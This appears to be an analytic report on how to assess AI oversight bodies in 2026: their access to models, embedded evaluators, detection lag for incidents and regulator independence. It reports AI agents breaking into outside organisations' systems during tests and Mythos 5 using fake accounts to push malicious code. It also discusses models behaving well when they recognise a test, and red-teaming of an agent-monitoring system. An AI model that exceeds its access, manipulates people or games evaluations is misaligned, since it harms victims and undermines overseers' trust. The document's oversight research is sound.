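A coverage rate needs a clear denominator. Suppose the assessor counts the Mythos and GPT-6 models released from April to mid-September 2026, and treats Mythos and Fable versions of the same model as one. That gives four releases: Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The UK institute certainly tested one before release and probably tested two more:

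Confirmed only: 1 ÷ 4 = 25 per cent

Confirmed and probable: 3 ÷ 4 = 75 per cent

The institute's coverage was therefore between 25 and 75 per cent, and probably near the top of that range. Including Opus 5.5, which belongs to a different series, lowers the range to between 20 and 60 per cent. The institute covered OpenAI's only release in the original count and at most two of Anthropic's three. One more launch could change any of these figures substantially. The count also depends on which models journalists wrote about, and an exclusion is more newsworthy than a routine test.

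For CAISSI, the same calculation gives a range of 0 to 100 per cent. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to comparable American organisations, and the centre may have been one of them. But CAISSI had stopped publishing its safety reports by August, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. The range is wide mainly because the centre discloses too little to show how much it tests.

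The American government caused some of the gaps in Britain's test access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the companies were holding back Opus 5.5 and two further GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, from the UK AI Security Institute. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) explained that the White House wanted American officials to review new models first. The White House had dropped the request by 12 October, according to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). More testers would not have helped the institute during those weeks, because the obstacle was political.

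In response to the dispute, Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more American restrictions and called it unserious for British strategy to rely on the institute beyond two years. The October reversal suggests that McBride's forecast was too confident, but it shows that a foreign government could interrupt the institute's work at short notice.

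ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the agency still could not use, according to The Next Web. An assessor who recorded only that ENISA has access to Mythos would miss that the access came about three months late and was one version behind.

Evidence on other developers is weaker. The AI Security Institute lists a research agreement with Google DeepMind on its website, but joint research doesn't prove that it tests Google's models before release. The institute also compared closed models' cyber abilities with those of two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it could test without the developers' permission. It found that the open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

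### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said evaluators would have "employee-like access". Both companies have started, on different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

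Other evaluators have weaker rights than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. An assessor who counted METR and SecureBio as two embedded evaluators would treat very different rights as equal.

The first results from this access show why publication terms matter. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and listed what it could and could not discuss. Readers know how much evidence is missing but must trust METR's judgement of it. A public body with the right to see the full version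 could check that judgement.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will examine alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

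These terms give assessors less access than an employee has. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons. METR's assessment is also narrower than the one it proposed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that nobody could read OpenAI's internal messages and said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

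OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff. Apollo also has the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. That is a fair reading of the published terms, although OpenAI's evaluators had barely begun work when he wrote.

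All of these evaluators are private organisations that the companies selected. The EU AI Office, the UK institute and CAISI don't hold this access themselves. An assessor can count it as a substitute for a public body's own access if the body receives the findings and can question the evaluators. Otherwise it belongs in the background notes.

### Continuous supervision as in banking

Bank supervisors monitor banks continuously instead of waiting for them to launch a product. Wills proposed the same approach for AI in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. Supervisors would have broad rights to information and discretion over how to use it. They could read internal documents, attend meetings, interview employees at every level and request more information when something looked wrong.

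Wills proposes a law that would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing, unless the developer accepted supervision. Companies would begin by sending regular reports. Officials might respond to a small problem with informal advice and to a serious one by delaying a release, requiring changes or, in extreme cases, revoking a licence. They would also learn about models that a company uses only internally, which testing before release can miss.

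Regular contact helps officials learn what is normal at each company. An inspector who visits every month will probably notice if a safety team stops attending product meetings, while one who visits only once may not.

Supervision of this kind needs many staff. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of America's eight largest bank holding companies. The same staffing for the seven developers in the earlier coverage grid would take 105 to 140 people. The EU's AI safety unit has 38, or about five per developer.

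Close contact with companies also creates risks. Supervisors may come to share the outlook of the people they meet every week, or hope for a job there at several times their salary. Wills called this a weak form of regulatory capture. Supervisors' discretion can also lead to arbitrary decisions and leave companies unsure how to comply. Outsiders find both problems hard to detect because much of the relationship is confidential. For example, there may be no public record that a supervisor accepted a weak safeguard.

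*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills's longer article, would therefore allow supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal and the goal is important enough to justify the risks of giving supervisors discretion. Whether AI meets those conditions depends partly on how far officials can rely on published reports and occasional tests. The redactions in METR's report and the growing use of unreleased models strengthen the case for supervision. To look for signs of capture, the assessor can check how many supervisors later join the developers, how often officials rotate between companies, and whether an outside auditor reviews decisions not to act.

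*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) mentions Hungary's proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. A permanent team would go further than the AI Act's existing powers, which tie technical access to a particular evaluation. The proposal by itself gives the AI Office no new access, so an assessor should record it as a plan.

### Whether testers can judge what they see

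An assessor needs separate evidence of a body's technical ability, because a body can have excellent access to models and still learn little. The assessor can ask whether the body's staff can design their own tests, repeat a developer's result, and find something the developer missed.

The UK institute can design tests. It built two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model tries to carry out a long attack. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step attack on one of them, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version had finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. The newer version was also the first model to solve the other range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

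Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but not to measure how often it succeeds. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate between about 7 and 65 per cent, and six in ten with about 26 to 88 per cent. These ranges overlap so much that the first simulation alone doesn't prove the newer version was better. An assessor should look for margins of error in an oversight body's reports, since their absence suggests staff may be reading too much into small differences.

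To repeat a developer's result, testers need the same version of the model, the same instructions and tools, and the same way of marking the answers. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. In some tests of dangerous abilities, the company counted a refusal as a success, on the cautious assumption that the model could have done the task. If a model completes 40 tasks out of 100, refuses 20 and fails 40, OpenAI's method gives a score of 60 per cent, while counting refusals as failures gives 40 per cent. A body that didn't know about this choice might accuse the company of an error or, worse, copy its score without understanding it.

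The strongest sign of ability is finding a fault that the developer missed. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. With good access and the right skills, two people did work that a much larger team with only a public interface could not have attempted.

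Good judgement can also mean noticing that the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how much its model was speeding up their work. METR considered the sample too small and the questions too crude, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR needed to understand survey methods and AI research to judge this, but it did not need access to the weights.

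Deep access can overwhelm a small team. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI, at most 18 person-days on site. They had so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An assessor should ask how much of the material staff read or checked themselves.

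A third party could also test a body's ability directly by planting ten faults in copies of a model and giving the copies to the body's testers without saying what the faults are. Finding seven of them would be better evidence of the team's ability than its members' degrees. The result applies only to similar faults, and the exercise needs a developer's cooperation unless it uses an open model.

### When models recognise a test

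Even skilled testers with deep access can get misleading results, because a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Tests often contain clues, such as an unusually tidy set of files or an overly obvious temptation. A model whose training has linked such clues to careful behaviour will behave well when they are present, whether or not it is conscious or plans to deceive.

A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly distort their results. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 10 per cent of the situations it treats as real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of the tests, testers will see dangerous behaviour in only 2 per cent of their trials and underestimate the risk by a factor of five. Running more of the same trials would make them more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

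*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) describes a UK institute's test in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 more aggressive than the other models they tested. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagreed about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognised the test. Better training would make the result reassuring, but if the models recognised the test, their good behaviour is little evidence of how they would act outside it.

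Deeper access helps to separate the two explanations. Testers can search the reasoning traces for signs that a model has identified a test, and compare its behaviour when those signs are present and when they are absent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that such access is possible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR their most capable internal models and the raw traces. But a trace may leave out what influenced the answer, and OpenAI has said that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

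Testers can also compare their results with records of ordinary use. They need the company's logs to do this, and privacy rules may limit what they can read. If a model breaks rules in 1 per cent of real tasks inside the company but never in comparable tests, the tests are missing something. In the performance entry for access, an assessor should note whether the body looked for signs that the model recognised it was being tested, and whether it compared its results with real use. If it did neither, a clean result shows only how the model behaved during testing.

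## Measure what the body learns about incidents, and how late

Even good tests miss some failures, so an oversight body also needs to hear when something goes wrong at a developer. Detection lag is the time between an event at a developer and when the body learns of it. In 2026, AI agents from at least four developers entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. These incidents offer a clearer chance to measure the lag than most earlier ones.

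### Five cases from 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests between April and July, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

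Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during a test by the security firm Irregular, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. Meta also disclosed a case linked to Irregular's tests. It said the model had not escaped a secure environment or carried out an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

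| Case | Event | Developer knew | An authority knew | Public knew | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | By 16 July (law enforcement); by 21 July (European Commission) | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September (portal's operator); about 19 September (Australia's AI Safety Institute) | 24 September | OpenAI |
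| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | 24 July | By 30 July (European Commission) | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google's three companies | May | Late July | Unknown (US federal authorities) | 18 September | Irregular |
| Meta | Unknown | Late July | Unknown | By 18 September | Probably Irregular |

The Hugging Face row has two public dates because the victim disclosed the attack before anyone knew who the attacker was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face went public on 16 July and had already told law enforcement. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) noted that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it was affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked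 them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

The Medicare dates are the most reliable because they come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged these messages into a timeline. Some reports date the breach to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States.

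Published accounts can also change. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected the length of the attack and the description of the affected data after its first detailed reconstruction. An assessor should therefore note which version of a statement each date came from.

### How long each step took

The lag is easier to interpret when the assessor divides it into the time the developer took to learn of the incident and the time it then took to tell an authority. Where only the month is known, the table below gives the shortest and longest possible lags. In the table, "late July" means 21 to 31 July.

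| Case | Event to developer's knowledge | Developer's knowledge to notification | Event to public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 0–1 day (European Commission) | 5 days; 10 for OpenAI's role |
| Medicare | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days (portal's operator) | 97 days |
| Anthropic's earliest incident | 85–114 days | 0–6 days (European Commission) | 91–120 days |
| Google | 51–91 days | Unknown | 110–140 days |

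In the Anthropic and Medicare cases, authorities heard about the incidents late mostly because the developers themselves didn't know about them. The victims often didn't know either. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without his company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

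The discoveries were also connected. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure and had identified all three incidents by the next day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Irregular alerted Google after the Hugging Face news. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that followed the same attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If Hugging Face's security team had missed the intrusion, the public might not have heard of any of these cases by the end of the summer. An oversight body that had received no incident reports by June 2026 therefore had little reason to conclude that no incidents had occurred.

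The Medicare case also had a delay inside the government. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read the email. The news took nine days from the sending of the email to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Counting from the breach, the institute's detection lag was about 92 days:

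up to 54 days until OpenAI knew + at least 29 until it sent the email + 9 within government = 92 days

Better monitoring by OpenAI would have shortened the longest part of the lag, a legal deadline would have shortened the next, and an agreed contact point would have shortened the last. The government fully controlled only the last part, so a body with excellent procedures can still learn about incidents late if the developers it oversees don't monitor their agents.

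OpenAI has since reported at least one breach faster. Kwon told the hearing in October that the company now monitors training in real time and had alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon chose this example while apologising for the earlier delay, so it may not be typical. An assessor would want the lag for every incident since real-time monitoring began, including any that the monitoring missed.

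### What the European Commission knew

The European Commission had said little in public about the Hugging Face attack, but its officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A day earlier, shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, had complained that Europe's response to the attack had been "silence", as Soares reported.

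In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.

The two accounts are compatible because the officials in July were talking about two known disclosures, while Virkkunen was talking about several months of incidents at more companies. She did not say which cases came from the press, so it is impossible to calculate their share. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) noted that the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. The Commission therefore could not know whether the reports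 it had covered most of the incidents or only a few.

The EU AI Office's performance entry for detection in December 2026 would therefore be mixed. Companies promptly warned the Commission about incidents they were about to publicise, but there is no similar evidence for incidents they did not plan to publicise, which are a harder test of a reporting system.

### Duties to report

The AI Act's duty to report without undue delay applies to serious incidents, which the Act defines by consequences such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An incident in which an agent reads non-sensitive statistics and damages nothing may not meet that definition. Google similarly argued that its case did not warrant public disclosure because Gemini did no damage and stopped when it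 recognised the mistake.

Signatories of the EU's code of practice promise to file a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if the model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* summarised the EU duty as reporting "immediately", which is stricter than either deadline.

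The Act's disputed research exemption could also apply to these accidents because they happened during testing. However, Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks from developing their most capable models (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the 2026 incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If it doesn't, the reports sent to the Commission were partly voluntary, and companies could stop sending them.

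California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services. Several of the law's incident categories require death or injury, so the state might never hear about a case like the Medicare one. Australia had no such duty in 2026 but was considering one, which OpenAI said it would support.

A reporting deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident can shorten only the delay after that point. If Australia had required a report within five days, and OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August, Services Australia would have received the report by 17 August, 59 days after the event instead of 83. To shorten the 54 days before OpenAI learned of the breach, the law would have to require monitoring as well as reporting. An assessor should therefore look for both duties and check when the reporting period begins.

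### Whistleblowers and outside investigators

An employee can tell an oversight body what a company knows but hasn't reported. The EU AI Office opened an anonymous channel for this in November 2025, and EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Many of the relevant employees work in the United States, where that protection may not help them. California's frontier AI law protects some employees who report serious risks.

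At least a few people at OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for 29 days before the company sent its email, so a whistleblower could have shortened the lag by about four weeks. Nobody could have reported the breach in July, because OpenAI had not yet noticed it. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September after one of its researchers resigned over safety, but the order of events does not prove that the resignation led to the report. To judge a whistleblower channel, the assessor can ask how many messages it received from developers' staff, how long officials took to follow them up, and whether any contained new information.

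Outside investigators can learn more than a company's first report contains, but the company often limits what they can examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack but restricted them to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their detailed 91-page analysis came out on 26 August. By then OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally, but that breach happened in June, outside the investigation's dates, so an official who relied on the analysis would not have learned about it.

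Parliaments can sometimes do better. The detailed Medicare timeline exists because Australian senator Fatima Payman requested the government's correspondence. The Australian parliamentary inquiry also got OpenAI to explain its delay publicly. But such scrutiny starts after an incident is known, so it is more useful for measuring a delay than for shortening it.

### Why a count of incidents is ambiguous

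Suppose an authority receives 6 incident reports one year and 12 the next. Incidents may have become more common, or developers may have found and reported a larger share of them. If developers reported 30 per cent of 20 incidents in the first year and 75 per cent of 16 in the second, reports would double even though incidents fell by a fifth.

The same problem affects comparisons between companies. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, while Anthropic had disclosed four cases. OpenAI's agents may well have caused more trouble, but OpenAI was also spending more than $500,000 a day searching old records with about 7,000 processors. Anthropic had searched too, and told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding a similar breach of an Australian government site. An assessor can't rank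 the two companies by their totals without knowing how thorough each search was. Ranking them this way would also penalise the company that searches hardest and discourage the others from searching.

The number of incidents also depends on what the assessor counts as one. The OECD's monitor has a single entry for Anthropic's three break-ins. OpenAI (2026) said its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, so that case could count as one incident or five. An assessor should choose a rule, such as one incident for each affected organisation, and apply it to every source.

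Dividing the number of incidents by the number of test runs corrects for growing use. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 runs. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs. If the company ran ten times as many tests the next year and had ten times as many incidents, the rate would be unchanged. The rate includes only incidents that the review could detect. It also assumes that the runs are independent, although a single fault in a test environment can cause several incidents.

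### Compare two lists of incidents

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many incidents nobody has reported. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

For an oversight body, one list can be the incidents that developers reported to it and the other those that journalists found. Suppose the authority has 12, the press has 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The authority knew about 6 of the 10 press incidents, so its estimated detection rate is 60 per cent. If its 12 reports are 60 per cent of the total, there were 20 incidents:

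12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The two lists contain 16 different incidents, so the method implies that 4 are missing from both.

The estimate is valid only if both lists cover the same kinds of incident over the same period and contain no false reports, and the assessor matches the entries correctly. An incident on one list must also be no more likely than any other to appear on the second. This last condition often fails because dramatic incidents attract both journalists and official reports, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

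Press coverage can also prompt companies to report incidents. Suppose there were 30 incidents. The authority hears of 9 through its own channels, and journalists independently find 10, including 3 of those 9. After reading the news, companies report 3 more of the journalists' cases to the authority. The authority now knows of 12 incidents and the press of 10, with 6 on both lists, as in the first example. The formula again gives a total of 20 and a detection rate of 60 per cent. But the authority knows of only 12 of the 30 incidents, or 40 per cent, and it learned of only 9, or 30 per cent, without help from the press.

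An assessor who knows when each report arrived can correct the total by removing the 3 late reports. This leaves 9 incidents on the authority's list and an overlap of 3, and 9 × 10 ÷ 3 gives the correct total of 30.

This correction doesn't help when both lists depend on the same decision by the company. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about incidents they were about to announce publicly. The assessor would keep those reports because they came before the press coverage, but the incidents were on both lists because the companies chose to disclose them. A list compiled from the news has the same weakness. The OECD's monitor collects incidents automatically from news sources, according to the AI Incident Database, so it can serve as the press list but not as a third, independent list.

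The method can also understate detection. If companies see no need to report widely covered cases and mostly report those the press has missed, the overlap between company reports and press coverage will be too small.

Small numbers also make the estimate imprecise. If one pair of matched entries describes different incidents, the overlap falls from 6 to 5 and the estimated total rises from 20 to 24. Even with perfect matching, an overlap of 6 out of 10 has a wide margin, about 26 to 88 per cent, the same as for six successes in ten cyber tests. The 2026 cases suit the method less well than this example, because the Commission has not published its list and many of the known incidents share a few causes. For example, Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's cases all involved the same testing firm.

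An assessor can still use part of the method by counting the press-reported incidents that the authority knew about before publication. This count doesn't give the total number of incidents, but it requires few assumptions, and an official can check it in an afternoon.

### Separate incidents from detection

The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a different approach in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989). Inspectors' records contained only the violations they had noticed, so a plant with a clean record could be safe or could have had a careless inspector. Feinstein dealt with this by estimating two equations together. One predicts whether a plant breaks the rules, from facts about the plant and its owner. The other predicts whether an inspector notices a violation, from facts about the inspector and the inspection. The record depends on both:

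chance of a recorded violation = chance of a violation × chance of detecting it

He found that inspectors differed considerably in how likely they were to detect violations. Some violations therefore went unrecorded, and a plant's official record depended partly on who inspected it. He later set out the general method, detection-controlled estimation, for use on other problems such as tax evasion.

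Suppose two inspectors visit similar plants, and one records violations on 30 per cent of visits while the other records them on 15 per cent. The second inspector probably detects half as many violations as the first. But the true rate could be 30 per cent if the first inspector notices everything, or 60 per cent if the first notices only half. Comparing inspectors shows only their relative skill. To get the true rate, the researcher needs to know that some inspector misses almost nothing, or has to make assumptions about the mathematical form of the two equations. Those assumptions can greatly affect the answer.

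In AI, whoever searches a developer's records plays the role of the inspector. The method needs many searches, with the same searchers examining different companies, but in 2026 most developers searched their own records. A company with weak controls on its agents may also have weak monitoring, and with four or five companies there is no way to separate the two, so the results would depend almost entirely on the assumptions.

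### Records that would allow an estimate

Better records would make both methods more useful. For every incident, the authority needs to know when it happened, when the developer learned of it, when it was reported, when it was published (if it was), and who found it. It also needs a shared reference number to prevent double counting, and a note of how many runs the developer searched and how. Developers already hold most of this information. OpenAI is reviewing tests back to November 2025.

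Random checks would be even more valuable, because the assessor would no longer depend on what companies or journalists notice. Suppose a developer records 10 million runs in a quarter, and outside auditors search a random 2 per cent of them and find 3 incidents. The auditors would estimate 3 ÷ 0.02 = 150 incidents across all the runs. With only 3 finds, the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 440. A firmer figure would need a larger sample, but no new assumptions.

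The auditors may miss incidents too. The authority can measure how often by hiding ten artificial incidents in the sample. If the auditors find eight, their detection rate is about 80 per cent, and the estimate rises from 150 to about 190. Unlike a comparison of two inspectors, this test shows how much a particular inspector misses. If the developer had reported 60 incidents to the authority for the same quarter, the authority's detection rate would be about a third.

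## Test independence from developers and from government

An oversight body that finds a problem achieves little if a company or a minister can stop it from acting. De facto independence is the body's freedom in practice to go against the wishes of either. Political scientists have measured this at regulators of telecoms, energy, finance and other industries, though they have studied independence from politicians more than from companies.

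### Independence on paper

In *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, Gilardi (2005) scored 106 regulators in 17 West European countries from 0 to 1. Each score averages five parts: the status of the agency's head, the status of its board, its relationship with government and parliament, its control over money and staff, and its regulatory powers. Officials answered questionnaires about their agencies' statutes, so the index measures written rules.

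An agency gets a score for each rule. It gets 0.60 if its head has a five-year term and 0 if the head has no fixed term. Appointment by one or two ministers scores 0, while appointment involving both parliament and government scores 0.75. An agency gets 0.67 if it sends the government an annual report for information only, and 0.33 if the government must approve the report.

Suppose a minister appoints the head for five years, renewable once. The head must be independent, cannot hold another government office, and can lose the job only for reasons unrelated to policy. If the six answers count equally, the head's status scores:

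(0.60 + 0 + 0.67 + 1 + 0.50 + 1) ÷ 6 = 0.63

If a new law lets the minister dismiss the head at will, the 0.67 becomes 0 and the result falls to 0.52. Because this is one of five parts, the agency's total score falls by only 0.02, even though the head may now be afraid to contradict the minister. An assessor should therefore read the individual answers as well as the total.

The total would also barely distinguish the three AI bodies. Gilardi gave a 0 where a ministry regulated an industry directly, as in about a fifth of his sample. The EU AI Office, the UK institute and CAISI all belong to larger government organisations, so they would probably score close to 0.

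### Independence in practice

In *Shall the law set them free?* (2012), Hanretty and Koop looked for political interference in the careers of agency heads. They collected the dates in office of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 countries and calculated two figures for each agency. Turnover is one divided by the average number of years a head stays, so an agency whose heads stay for five years has a turnover of 0.2. Vulnerability is the share of changes of government that were followed by a new agency head within six months.

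Politicians can dismiss a head they dislike, decline to reappoint them or make them want to resign, and all three raise turnover. But a head may also stay for years by doing what politicians want. Hanretty and Koop checked the 26 heads who had served for at least twelve years and found little sign of subservience, but this doesn't rule it out among heads who stay for five years.

Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, describe a broader method. It covers how often staff move between the agency and politics, how often the two sides meet, whether appointments are partisan, and how much politicians influence the agency's budget and organisation. It also includes similar questions about the companies the agency regulates. The results come closer to what an assessor wants to know, but the method takes far more work, and their comparison covers only 16 regulators.

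### Does the law produce independence?

Among those 16 regulators, formal independence explained about 5 per cent of the variation in independence from politicians. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's was less. Gilardi and Maggetti concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. However, with only 16 cases, their estimate is compatible with either no relationship or a strong one.

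Using a larger sample, Hanretty and Koop found that formal independence does help modestly. A formal score one standard deviation higher was associated with actual independence about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. The rule of law in the agency's country mattered more than twice as much.

This modest effect is fragile. The simple correlation between formal and actual independence was 0.03, so the effect appears only after adjusting for differences between countries. It also weakened when the researchers counted new heads appointed within nine or twelve months of a change of government, instead of six. Both studies found little connection before any adjustment, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

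Legal protection can also weaken over time. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher, 2022) describes how European politicians gave agencies significant powers and later politicised them. Independence does not guarantee good results either. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) found that the independence of competition authorities had no significant effect on inflation or foreign investment, although actual independence might matter where formal independence does not. Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent in law and in practice and had more than 2,500 staff, but it did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

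### CAISSI's leadership and reports in 2026

Several news outlets covered the American centre's troubles in 2026, but some of their claims are much better supported than others. *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* (MeriTalk) and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) covered the change of leadership in July. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) described the centre's position in November. CNA carried a Reuters summary of an article in The Information, a technology news site, but Reuters could not immediately confirm the article's claims.

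| Claim | Who says so | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Director Collin Burns left within days of his appointment in April | Several news outlets | Well established |
| The White House wanted him out because he had worked for Anthropic | Washington Post, relayed by MeriTalk | Not officially confirmed |
| His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months | Commerce Department spokesperson | Confirmed |
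| The centre stopped publishing its safety reports | Associated Press; Congress asked why in August | Well established, but the reason is unknown |
| Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help run the centre | A senior Commerce official, unnamed | Unconfirmed |
| Three senior staff were to move to the White House | A White House official, unnamed | Unconfirmed |
| Staff were asked to report informally to a White House office | Two former officials, unnamed | Unconfirmed |

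The last three claims support each other because they come from at least three people who spoke to two news organisations. However, they differ on whether the arrangement was formal, and the earlier article may have influenced the former officials. An assessor could reasonably write that the White House probably gained direct influence over the centre in 2026, without specifying the exact reporting line.

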